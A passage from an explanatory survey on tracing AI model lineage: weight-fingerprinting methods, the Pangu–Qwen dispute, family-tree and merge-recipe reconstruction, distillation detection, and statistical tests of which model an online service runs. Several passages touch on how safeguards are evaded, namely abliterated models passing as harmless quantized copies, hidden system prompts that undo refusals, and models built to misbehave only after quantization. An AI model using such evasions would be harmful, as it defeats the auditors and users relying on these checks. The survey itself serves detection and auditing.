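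The cosine's poor result on fine-tuned models is surprising because Tang and colleagues measured almost perfect scores for several such models. The two groups may have handled mismatched matrix sizes differently, for example when a fine-tuned model has extra tokens in its vocabulary.

AWM's weakest result was for a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3 pruned from an 8-billion-weight one. Its score was 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs, compared with about 355 for lightly fine-tuned models. That is still a clear match, but the lower score suggests that heavy enough pruning could erase the resemblance.

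Tong and colleagues tested quantized and merged models, which Zeng and colleagues did not. Their set of 58 models gave 696 related and unrelated pairs. For quantized models, related pairs always scored higher than unrelated ones with SeedPrints, HuRef's products and the standard-deviation curves, and did so 87% of the time with REEF. For merges, the rate for HuRef's products dropped slightly to 98%. The layer-to-layer method also worked for both, with average scores of 0.88 for quantized models and 0.81 for merges, against 0.25 for unrelated pairs.

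A high similarity score may not identify a merged model's exact parents. EvoLLM-JP-7B is a merge of three models, and in Zhang and colleagues' AttnDiff tests its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with each of them. But all three had been fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, so other Mistral variants would probably score almost as high. The scores can also miss models that another model was trained to imitate. FuseLLM-7B's developers started from Llama-2-7B and also trained it to imitate two other models. Its cosine similarity was 0.9997 with Llama-2-7B but only 0.02 and 0 with the other two, because learning from a model's output does not copy its weights.

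Perfect scores on test sets of this size still leave room for error. If a method raises no false alarms on 90 independent pairs, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3%. For 672 pairs, the limit is about 0.4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 90 pairs come from only 20 models and the 672 from seven families. AttnDiff shows why other people should repeat the tests. When Tang and colleagues ran it, unrelated models scored an average of 0.75, far above the 0.22 in its designers' summary. None of these results apply when someone deliberately hides a model's origin, and published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers once thought robust.

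### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub that accused Huawei of building Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which other researchers cite as Yoon and colleagues (2025), introduced the standard-deviation curves described above. The average correlation between the two models' curves was 0.927. HonestAGI called this an "extraordinary correlation" and concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen and continued its training, rather than training Pangu from scratch.

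Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied this the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that Huawei had trained it on its own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code from other projects and said it had followed the licenses. Using that code is compatible with the denial, because a developer can use Alibaba's published code without using Alibaba's weights.

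A reply on GitHub, which Chinese news outlets attributed to the Pangu team, challenged the measure by applying it to Baichuan2-13B, a model from another Chinese company. It reported correlations of 0.87 with an older Qwen model, 0.86 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.84 with Pangu. If those figures are right, 0.927 is only a little higher than the background for unrelated models. But three pairs that all include the same model are a very small control group, and the accused side chose them.

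Later tests by other researchers support the criticism. Tong and colleagues applied the standard-deviation measure to two small models that had started from different random numbers, and got 0.950. The scores of Zeng and colleagues' 90 unrelated pairs varied widely. As a result, even models barely changed by reinforcement learning, which should score close to 1, were only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair, and a score of 0.927 would stand out less.

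The measure did identify eight of the ten upcycled models in the same test, and upcycling is what HonestAGI alleged. A high correlation was therefore a good reason to investigate further, but how strongly it supports the allegation depends on how often unrelated models score as high. Suppose that 80% of upcycled models and 5% of unrelated ones would score at least 0.927, and that an investigator initially saw a one in 20 chance that Huawei had copied Qwen. The score would raise that chance to about 46%. If only 0.1% of unrelated models scored that high, it would raise the chance to about 98%. HonestAGI's control group was too small to distinguish between these cases.

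Two days after the first paper, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu posted an account on GitHub that accused colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own. Such an account could help investigators find the right records but could not show where the weights of Pangu Pro MoE came from.

Anyone could have gathered better evidence by comparing Pangu's public weights with Qwen's, using a method that first matches up the two models' matrices, and checking the result against a large group of unrelated models. Huawei could also have given an independent laboratory copies of the model saved early in training. If Pangu had started from Qwen, the earliest copies would have resembled it most.

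## Can a whole family tree or a merge recipe be reconstructed?

The dispute over Pangu involved one suspect model and one possible parent. An investigator who finds an unlabeled model on a server may have to consider thousands of possible parents, many of them very similar because they were fine-tuned from the same base. Even if the investigator knows that the model descends from Llama, that isn't enough to tell whether its maker started from Meta's official release or from a variant that had already lost its refusal behavior.

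Researchers can reconstruct much of a family tree. On real model families from Hugging Face, the most accurate method described here found about 80% of the documented links, and it relied heavily on upload dates. They can also recover the proportions of a merge, sometimes to within about 0.01, but only if they test the models that were merged.

### How MoTHer builds a tree

MoTHer (Model Tree Heritage Recovery), the algorithm that Horwitz and colleagues introduced in 2024, works from the weights alone. It starts by measuring the distance between every pair of models. If $u_l$ and $v_l$ are the weights of layer $l$ in two models with $L$ layers, the distance is

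$$D(u,v)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|u_l-v_l\|$$

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models. For LoRA variants, MoTHer instead uses the rank of the difference between two models' weights. If two variants of the same base have LoRA ranks $r_1$ and $r_2$, their weights differ by a matrix of rank at most $r_1+r_2$ in each layer.

MoTHer next sorts the models into families. Models from different bases are much further apart than related models, so an ordinary clustering program can separate the families if the user specifies how many to expect.

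The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, so it can't show which model came first. For this, MoTHer uses kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie very far from the average. With $\mu$ as the average weight in a layer and $E$ as an average over that layer's weights, a model's score is

$$k(u)=\sum_{l}\frac{E[(u_l-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(u_l-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

Horwitz and colleagues found that this score rises during the broad training that produces a base model and falls during fine-tuning. If one of two models was fine-tuned from the other, the one with the higher score is probably the parent.

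The last step combines the two kinds of evidence into a score for each possible parent-child link. The score is the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if their kurtosis suggests the opposite direction. MoTHer then selects the set of links with the lowest total score in which one model is the root, every other model has exactly one parent, and no model is its own ancestor. This is a minimum directed spanning tree, and a standard algorithm finds it.

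Suppose that A and B are 2 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart. A has the highest kurtosis and C the lowest, and the penalty is 0.7. Four of the possible trees are:

| Tree | Distances | Penalties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the parent of B, and B of C | 2 + 2 | 0 | 4.0 |
| B is the parent of both A and C | 2 + 2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| A is the parent of both B and C | 2 + 3 | 0 | 5.0 |
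| C is the parent of B, and B of A | 2 + 2 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

The distances alone would leave a three-way tie. The penalties break it in favor of the first tree.

### Why the first results did not hold up

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer mainly on vision transformers, which recognize images. Each test collection had 105 models in five families. MoTHer placed 100% of links correctly when the models were LoRA variants of different ranks, 96% when the ranks were the same, 94% after full fine-tuning, and 90% when a family mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning. Accuracy fell to 79% for a larger tree with 121 models over five levels. In another collection, deleting 90% of the models' weights reduced accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

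They also tried MoTHer on five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and got three of the four links right. They had to specify that the versions were successive stages of broad training, which reverses the kurtosis rule. A user who guessed the wrong kind of training could get a tree with its links pointing backwards.

Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) tested MoTHer on a harder task in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*. Each experiment had ten base models with twelve descendants apiece. When the descendants were successive snapshots from a single training run, MoTHer's F1 score was 0.82. It dropped to 0.09 when the descendants differed in random seed, 0.08 when they differed in learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and zero when they differed in training algorithm.

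MoTHer's accuracy in these experiments was still nearly 99%, but a program that never predicted a link would have scored slightly higher, at 99.3%. Both figures are high because only 120 of the 16,770 possible links among the 130 models are real.

The gap may arise because Horwitz and colleagues mostly trained siblings on different sets of images, whereas Falk and colleagues trained all of theirs on the same set. Siblings that learn the same task from the same parent are probably much harder to tell apart. Hugging Face has many such siblings, because people often try several settings and upload all the results.

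### The Model Atlas

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tree with a graph in which a merged model can have several parents. It also adds rules drawn from about 400,000 documented relationships on Hugging Face.

The most useful rule for telling parent from child is that the parent was usually uploaded first, as it was in 99.73% of the documented pairs. Another rule treats exact duplicates and quantized copies as the ends of branches, because 99.41% of quantized models had no children. Without this second rule, the program can easily mistake a quantized copy for the parent, since the copy and the parent are almost equally far from every other model.

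A third rule deals with the siblings that cause trouble for MoTHer. Saving a model repeatedly during training produces a chain, in which each snapshot is the parent of the next. Trying several settings from the same starting point produces a fan of siblings. Models with similar weights also have similar upload dates in a chain, but often don't in a fan. The program uses this correlation to distinguish the two patterns, then links a model to its nearest neighbor in a chain or to the oldest of its near neighbors in a fan.

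This table shows the percentage of models whose parents each method identified in three families:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parent for every model | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| MoTHer | 33% | 19% | 51% |
| Atlas method | 79% | 80% | 85% |

On the Llama family, MoTHer did worse than assigning every model to the most popular parent. Without the rule about quantized copies, the Atlas method's accuracy on the same family fell from 80% to 37%.

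These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on undocumented models. The correct answers came from uploaders' own records, so the test could include only models whose makers had named a parent. When a merge's model card listed its parents, the program copied them from the card. Upload dates are good evidence about ordinary users' models but weaker evidence in a dispute, because a company might publish its original model after someone else releases a stolen derivative.

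*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that infers parentage without the weights, using the probabilities that each model assigns to given pieces of text. Fine-tuning on medical questions, for example, raises the probability of the right answers to those questions, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. If one model has improved on medicine and another on both medicine and law, the first may well be the parent. Given the original training examples, the method identified 74% of parents in 25 small trees, compared with 17% or less for random guessing. But it needs a list of every task in the family's history and assumes that no intermediate model is missing.

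### Checking for a direct parent

Lineage attestation checks a single claim, such as a company's assertion that a rival fine-tuned its model. Shang, Li and colleagues presented a method for this in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (USENIX Security, 2026). The method assumes that a parent model's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what it lost or changed.

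To represent the second part, they construct an artificial model. If $\theta_P$ and $\theta_C$ are the weights of the parent and child, and $\theta_0$ the weights from which the parent's own training began, the artificial model has the weights

$$\theta_\Delta=\theta_0+\theta_P-\theta_C$$

The method gives the parent, the child and the artificial model the same 300 prompts, collects five answers to each prompt from each model, and turns each model's answers into a vector. A small trained network combines the child's vector with the artificial model's. The method then computes the cosine between the result and the parent's vector.

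In one group of image classifiers, scores typically peaked at 0.83–0.88 for a true parent, 0.54–0.57 for a grandparent, and 0.39–0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. The method can therefore help reject a false claim by someone who owns only the grandparent. Among language models, it identified 97% of true relationships in a Llama family, with a 2% false positive rate, and 99% in a Qwen family, with a 1% false positive rate.

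The method requires both models' weights, the parent's starting weights, suitable prompts, and known parent-child pairs for training the comparison network. It suits a court case in which a judge can order both sides to hand over files, but would be impractical for searching a whole hosting site.

### modelDNA

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA for that kind of search. A user enters the name of a repository, and the program compares the model with a database of 37 base models. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer because the program downloads only part of the model. It reads the header of each weight file, which lists where every matrix begins and ends, and then requests the parts it needs. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads between 100 and 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

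modelDNA samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from each matrix. The positions of these blocks depend on the matrix's role, layer and size, not on its values, so samples from two models with the same shape come from exactly the same positions. The cosine between the samples is therefore a good estimate of the cosine between the full matrices.

The program combines that cosine with three other measures: the standard-deviation curves from the Pangu dispute, the largest singular values, and the small vectors of scaling factors and biases between the large matrices. A statistical model converts the four measures into a probability of common descent. If the program cannot compute a measure, it uses the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence never counts in favor of a match.

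Each scan ends in one of eight verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The weights match a reference model |
| Quantized copy | The weights match, apart from their precision |
| Fine-tune | Someone has trained a reference model further |
| Same lineage | The model descends from a reference model but has changed more |
| Likely merge | The model strongly matches two different families |
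| Same family, unresolved | The evidence is suggestive, or close relatives tie |
| No match | Nothing in the database appears related |
| Insufficient | There is too little usable evidence |

The program gives a positive verdict only when the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports the evidence as suggestive. Bin Adil and Aamir accept that the 0.90 threshold will miss some related models, because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make.

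modelDNA was tested on LineageBench, a set of 15 public models whose parentage their publishers had documented. Two were left out of the scoring because modelDNA was expected to abstain on them. For each of the other 13, it ranked the true parent first among eight candidates. It also reported no false relationships in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest probability it assigned to a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it assigned to an unrelated model was 0.66.

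This is a very good result, but the test was small, so the true false positive rate could still be almost 3%, and the comparisons reused the same few models. Bin Adil and Aamir also fitted the probabilities to artificial examples, and they advise users to trust the rankings more than the exact values.

### Working out a merge recipe

Because modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, it can also estimate the proportions of a merge. Most merging methods take a weighted sum of the parents' weights, at least approximately. If $x_0$ is the sample from the shared base, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the samples from the other parents, and $y$ is the sample from the merge, then

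$$y\approx\alpha_0x_0+\alpha_1x_1+\dots+\alpha_nx_n,\qquad \alpha_0+\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_n=1$$

The weights sum to one even in task arithmetic, because its formula $B+\sum_i\lambda_i(W_i-B)$ is the same as $(1-\sum_i\lambda_i)B+\sum_i\lambda_iW_i$.

Solving directly for the $\alpha_i$ works badly. The parents are all fine-tuned from one base, so their samples are nearly identical, and very different proportions fit the merge almost equally well. The constraint solves this problem. Replacing $\alpha_0$ with $1-\alpha_1-\dots-\alpha_n$ and moving $x_0$ to the left gives

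$$y-x_0\approx\alpha_1(x_1-x_0)+\dots+\alpha_n(x_n-x_0)$$

The large part that all the models share is now gone, leaving only the change that each round of fine-tuning made. Changes from separate training runs usually point in very different directions. The program finds the $\alpha_i$ that minimize the squared error.

Suppose each sample has only three weights:

| Model | Sample | Difference from base |
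|---|---|---|
| Base | (100, 50, 80) | (0, 0, 0) |
| First parent | (102, 50, 81) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Second parent | (99, 53, 82) | (−1, 3, 2) |
| Merge | (100.9, 50.9, 81.2) | (0.9, 0.9, 1.2) |

The parents' differences are at right angles, since $2\cdot(-1)+0\cdot3+1\cdot2=0$. Each proportion is therefore easy to compute separately:

$$\alpha_1=\frac{2(0.9)+0(0.9)+1(1.2)}{2^2+0^2+1^2}=\frac{3}{5}=0.6$$

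$$\alpha_2=\frac{-1(0.9)+3(0.9)+2(1.2)}{(-1)^2+3^2+2^2}=\frac{4.2}{14}=0.3$$

The base supplies the remaining 0.1. Multiplying the three samples by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and adding them gives exactly (100.9, 50.9, 81.2).

In this example, the cosine between the merge and the base alone is already 0.99999, so a good fit does not prove that a model is a merge. The program therefore measures the fraction of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. An exact merge scores close to 1, a merge fine-tuned afterwards around 0.4, and a model that is merely a sibling of one candidate around 0.25. The program reports a merge only at 0.30 or above.

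Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on three models with known histories. NeuralPipe-7B combines two fine-tuned Mistral models in proportions that vary from layer to layer, with opposite patterns in the attention layers and the rest of the network. The program estimated that the model was 64% one parent and 36% the other overall, with a score of 0.78. Its layer-by-layer estimates correlated with the published recipe at 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the other layers. The main discrepancy was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical, so no method could separate their contributions.

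Monarch-7B has three parents, with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 but labeled the result ambiguous. The score was only 0.219, partly because Monarch's merge method randomly discards some of each parent's changes, which adds noise. Two of the parents had also changed in nearly the same direction. A lower threshold would have accepted this genuine merge, but also ordinary siblings.

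The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch. When the candidates were Monarch and two decoys, the program correctly attributed all the weight to Monarch. In an earlier attempt without Monarch on the list, it attributed 44% to one of the model's grandparents. The program didn't report a merge because the score was low, but an investigator who looked only at the percentages could have mistaken them for a recipe. All three examples also come from the Mistral family, so they can't show how well the method works on other families.

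### Cisco's study of Nemotron and Qwen

According to NVIDIA's documentation, some models in its Nemotron series began as Alibaba's Qwen models, some as Meta's Llama models, and some as models NVIDIA trained itself. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of these origins using Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which compares weights, and a tool from the company VAIL, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs. All four researchers work for Cisco or VAIL, and both companies have an interest in the result.

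For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalog and counted how many were Qwen models. They used the nearest 15 of 184 models for Cisco's tool and the nearest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL's. The averages follow the documented origins:

| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share, Cisco's tool | Qwen share, VAIL's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own base | 11.9% | 20.4% |
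| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Random labels would rarely produce such a clear ordering, but some of the models are close variants of each other, so the statistics overstate the strength of the evidence. The result supports NVIDIA's documentation and shows that Qwen's influence is often still detectable after another company has trained and renamed the model.

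The Qwen share is little help in judging any single model, however. With Cisco's tool, it ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own bases. VAIL's higher figure for the NVIDIA-based models might reflect training data that NVIDIA generated with Qwen, but Chang and colleagues could not distinguish this from other explanations.

Cisco also reports testing its kit directly on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. The kit misclassified four of the 111 pairs, all of which involved drastic changes, such as training a four-layer model to imitate a twelve-layer one or rebuilding a model's vocabulary.

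### Where these methods go wrong

Missing ancestors are a common problem. An algorithm that gives every model a parent will choose the best one available, even if the real parent isn't there. Of the 33,870 parent models that the Atlas researchers identified on Hugging Face, 1,612 had disappeared. Deleting one popular version of Stable Diffusion left 3,038 broken references. Private models never appear in a public database, so a reconstructed tree can show a grandparent as a parent.

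Merges within one family are also easy to miss, because a modelDNA scan reports a likely merge only if the model matches two families, and most merging methods combine models that share a base. The scan therefore labeled AlphaMonarch "same family, unresolved". The recipe program can do better, but someone first has to suspect a merge and choose the candidate models.

modelDNA also fails when the number of layers changes. SOLAR-10.7B's developers made it by enlarging a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA returned "no match" with a note about the different layer counts. An investigator who ignored the note would wrongly conclude that SOLAR-10.7B had no relatives in the database. Other methods, such as AWM, can help in such cases.

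For an investigator worried about safety, the most troubling error is confusing light fine-tuning with quantization. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b is a fine-tune of Llama 2 so light that the cosine similarity between the two models was 0.9998. Its makers also saved the weights in a different number format, and modelDNA classified the model as a quantized copy. Quantized copies are mistaken for fine-tunes too, because four-bit quantization can change the weights as much as light fine-tuning does.

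modelDNA would still identify the right parent in both cases, but the difference matters if someone has removed the model's refusals (abliteration). Abliteration usually changes the weights about as little as this fine-tuning did, so an abliterated model converted to a new number format might also look like a harmless quantized copy.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can start from random weights or from an unrelated base model, so it may share no weights with the teacher. Even an accurate weight comparison can't reveal this relationship. For example, FuseLLM-7B learned to imitate two models, but its cosines with both were close to zero.

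Some researchers have reported success with methods that compare activity inside the models. *REEF* (2024) concludes that its method can identify all of FuseLLM's sources, and Zhang and colleagues report AttnDiff scores of about 0.79 for both imitated models. But those scores, and REEF's scores of 0.67 and 0.62 for the same two models, are similar to the scores Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models, so they are very weak evidence of distillation.

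Shang and colleagues tried distilling the suspect back into a student model with the parent's architecture, then checking the student's lineage. For image classifiers, this detected 76% of students that reached 65% accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. It detected only 36% of students that reached 49% accuracy.

A teacher's developer can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to all the text the teacher generates. Training on this text leaves traces of the watermark in the student. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), a test for these traces detected 96% to 100% of students for each of four teachers, at a threshold that should wrongly flag at most 5% of other models. This works only if the developer added the watermark before the student's maker collected the text. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that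 needs only the student's weights and a list of possible teachers, so it could work even if the teacher's text had no watermark.

Researchers also disagree about whether such a student counts as a descendant. Chang and colleagues' definition includes formal distillation but excludes ordinary training on text that another model generated. This distinction may matter little to someone investigating a dangerous ability, because a student can learn the ability either way. In both cases, the developer's training records would be better evidence than the weights.

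## Can a user test which model an online service is running?

A user who sees only a service's answers can often show that the answers don't come from an unaltered copy of the advertised model, but showing why is much harder. The best tests almost always detect a swap between two different models. However, they often miss light quantization, and some can also flag a harmless change to the system prompt.

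### Asking the model

A user can ask the service which model it is, since many models learn during training to give their own name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four models and their 8-bit copies such questions, 500 times each. The answers gave at most a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and often refused or made something up.

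The operator can also change the answer with a system prompt. When one told three other models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, they usually said they were, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt. Honest operators do much the same when they give a customer-service assistant its own name.

A better approach is to compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. The tester can run the published weights if the model is open, or use the developer's official service to test a reseller if it is closed.

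In theory, the same weights always give the same answer to a given prompt when the temperature is set to zero. Cai and colleagues tried this with two open models and 100 prompts, and no online service's output ever matched their local copy's exactly. Different chips and serving software probably round calculations slightly differently, and a single changed token can change the rest of the answer. A tester therefore has to compare many answers statistically.

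### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the best-known test of this kind. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and the trusted copy, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each prompt. The similarity of two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

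If $P$ is the set of answers from the trusted copy and $Q$ the set from the service, the test computes the average similarity within each set and between the two. It combines them into an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

Suppose the only prompt is "The cat sat on", and the tester collects four two-word answers from each side:

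| Source | Answers |
|---|---|
| Trusted copy | the mat, the mat, the rug, the mat |
| Service | a mat, a rug, a mat, a sofa |

The trusted copy's answers form six pairs. All six pairs agree on the first word and three agree on the second, which makes nine matches, or 1.5 per pair. The service's six pairs have seven matches, or 1.17 per pair. There are sixteen ways to pair an answer from the trusted copy with one from the service, and these also have seven matches, or 0.44 per pair. The estimate is

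$$1.5+1.17-2(0.44)=1.79$$

To find out whether 1.79 is unusually large, the tester pools the eight answers and tries every way of splitting them into two groups of four. If both sides run the same model, the original split is as likely as any other to give a large value. Only two of the 70 splits, the original and the same split with the groups swapped, give a value of 1.79 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. A tester who uses the common threshold of 0.05 would conclude that the two sides differ. A real test has too many possible splits to try them all, so the program samples perhaps a thousand at random.

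In this example, the main difference is that the service produces "a" more often than "the". Quantization or fine-tuning could cause that, but so could a style instruction in the system prompt.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. Swaps between different models were easier to detect, with a power of 100% except within the Llama family. Within that family, for instance, the test distinguished Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B about 76% of the time.

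Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's failed every time, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed that they changed the models in ways that could affect the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a regulator could easily afford to repeat them. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses.)

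### Why quantized copies are hard to catch

Cai and colleagues got much weaker results when they used the same test on 8-bit copies. For smaller models, its power was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, the rate expected by chance at a threshold of 0.05. The test worked better for larger models, but it lost its power when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy. These results may be weaker partly because the earlier median includes watermarks and 4-bit copies, which probably change the answers more.

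Text classifiers trained using 10,000 answers from each version could not tell original models from their 8-bit copies. Their accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in the same series. Writing style can therefore help identify a model's family, but it does not reveal 8-bit compression.

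Standard benchmarks don't help much either in telling a model from its quantized copy. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Many customers would be happy with a copy that good, but an investigator has more reason to care, because someone can design a model to misbehave only after quantization.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the trusted copy to judge how typical each of the service's answers is:

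1. Choose 100 ordinary prompts. For each one, collect one answer from the service and 100 from the trusted copy.
2. Give every answer a score. At each token, list all the tokens the trusted copy could have produced there, from most to least likely, and note the position of the one that appears. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so surprising answers score higher.
3. Find where the service's answer ranks among the trusted copy's 100. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its rank is 0.30. Break any ties at random.
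4. Check whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if both sides run the same model.

For the last step, the program sorts the $n$ ranks from lowest to highest, $u_1$ to $u_n$, and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up their squared distances from evenly spread values:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

With four prompts, evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the actual ranks are 0.12, 0.40, 0.61 and 0.88, the statistic is 0.02, close to its minimum. If they are 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the statistic is 0.61, and identical models would produce a value that high less than 5% of the time. Ranks this high mean that the service's answers are consistently more surprising than the trusted copy's.

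This table compares the new test with model equality testing when both can send 100 queries to the service. The figures are the average power over every possible share of requests that the service might pass to the altered version, from none to all:

| Alteration | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
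| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden prompts that undo refusals | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests are poor at detecting 8-bit copies of a model, but good at detecting a hidden system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training.

The rank-based test is also less sensitive to trivial differences in the text. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's online service, the model equality test reported a difference every time, while the rank-based test reported one 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once they put the space back, the model equality test's rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test's main drawback is that it needs a local copy of the model, so it works only for models with public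 weights.

### Token log-probabilities

Some services return the logarithm of each token's probability. These numbers contain much more information than the token itself, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available without special hardware. But they vary between chips and serving programs even when the weights are the same. As of March 2025, OpenAI provided them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic provided none.

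Log-probabilities are particularly useful for noticing when a service changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token of output and test whether the average log-probabilities have shifted over time. This can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for users who get no log-probabilities, using only the first token of each answer.

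These methods compare the service with its own past behavior, so they do not identify the model. But if an inspector has already checked the files on a server, such monitoring could show when another inspection is due. It would be a rough substitute for the change reports that airlines send to Airbus.

### Does the service run a descendant of a known model?

If a company openly offers a fine-tuned model, that model will correctly fail any test of whether it is identical to the base model. An investigator may still want to know which base model it came from. Comparing the weights would usually settle this, but an investigator who doesn't have the weight files has to look for patterns in the model's answers that it inherited from the base model.

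Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same $T$ random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to predict. They then compute how often the candidate parent $f$ and the suspect $g$ continue with the same token:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_j)=g(x_j)\}$$

Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so $\mu$ is hard to interpret without a baseline. The tester therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of control models, and concludes that $f$ is the parent only if the suspect agrees with $f$ significantly more often than with any control. If the suspect agrees with $f$ on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with no control on more than 30%, descent from $f$ is a good explanation. If it agrees with one control on 44%, the test is inconclusive.

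In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the parents the method named were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true relationships (its recall). In the larger of two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the method began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent.

The controls matter even more. Precision in that collection fell below 10% with only four randomly chosen controls. The collection contained specialized models for tasks such as medicine and coding, and two coding models will look related if all the controls are general chatbots. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion weights.

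*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which replaces random prompts with about 300 that a program has optimized for one base model. Each prompt makes the base model slightly prefer one word over another as the start of its answer. Models derived from the base model often keep this slight preference, which is unlikely to appear in an unrelated model. The tester counts how many of the preferences the suspect model shares and compares that count with the counts for unrelated models. If the service returns only text, the tester has to send each prompt about 100 times to see which word is more common, which takes about 30,000 queries in all.

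Hu and colleagues tested this on five base models and almost 700 fine-tuned or quantized variants. Using text alone, they identified 81% to 98% of the descendants, depending on the base model and the type of change, with a false positive rate of at most 1.5%. The descendants they missed had typically become much worse at general tasks. Like a match between weights, a positive result does not show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

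### The CISPA audit of resellers

The largest recent audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined services that resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. The study, led by the German research center CISPA, identified 17 such services through the code that accompanies research papers and found 187 papers that had used them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since shut down.

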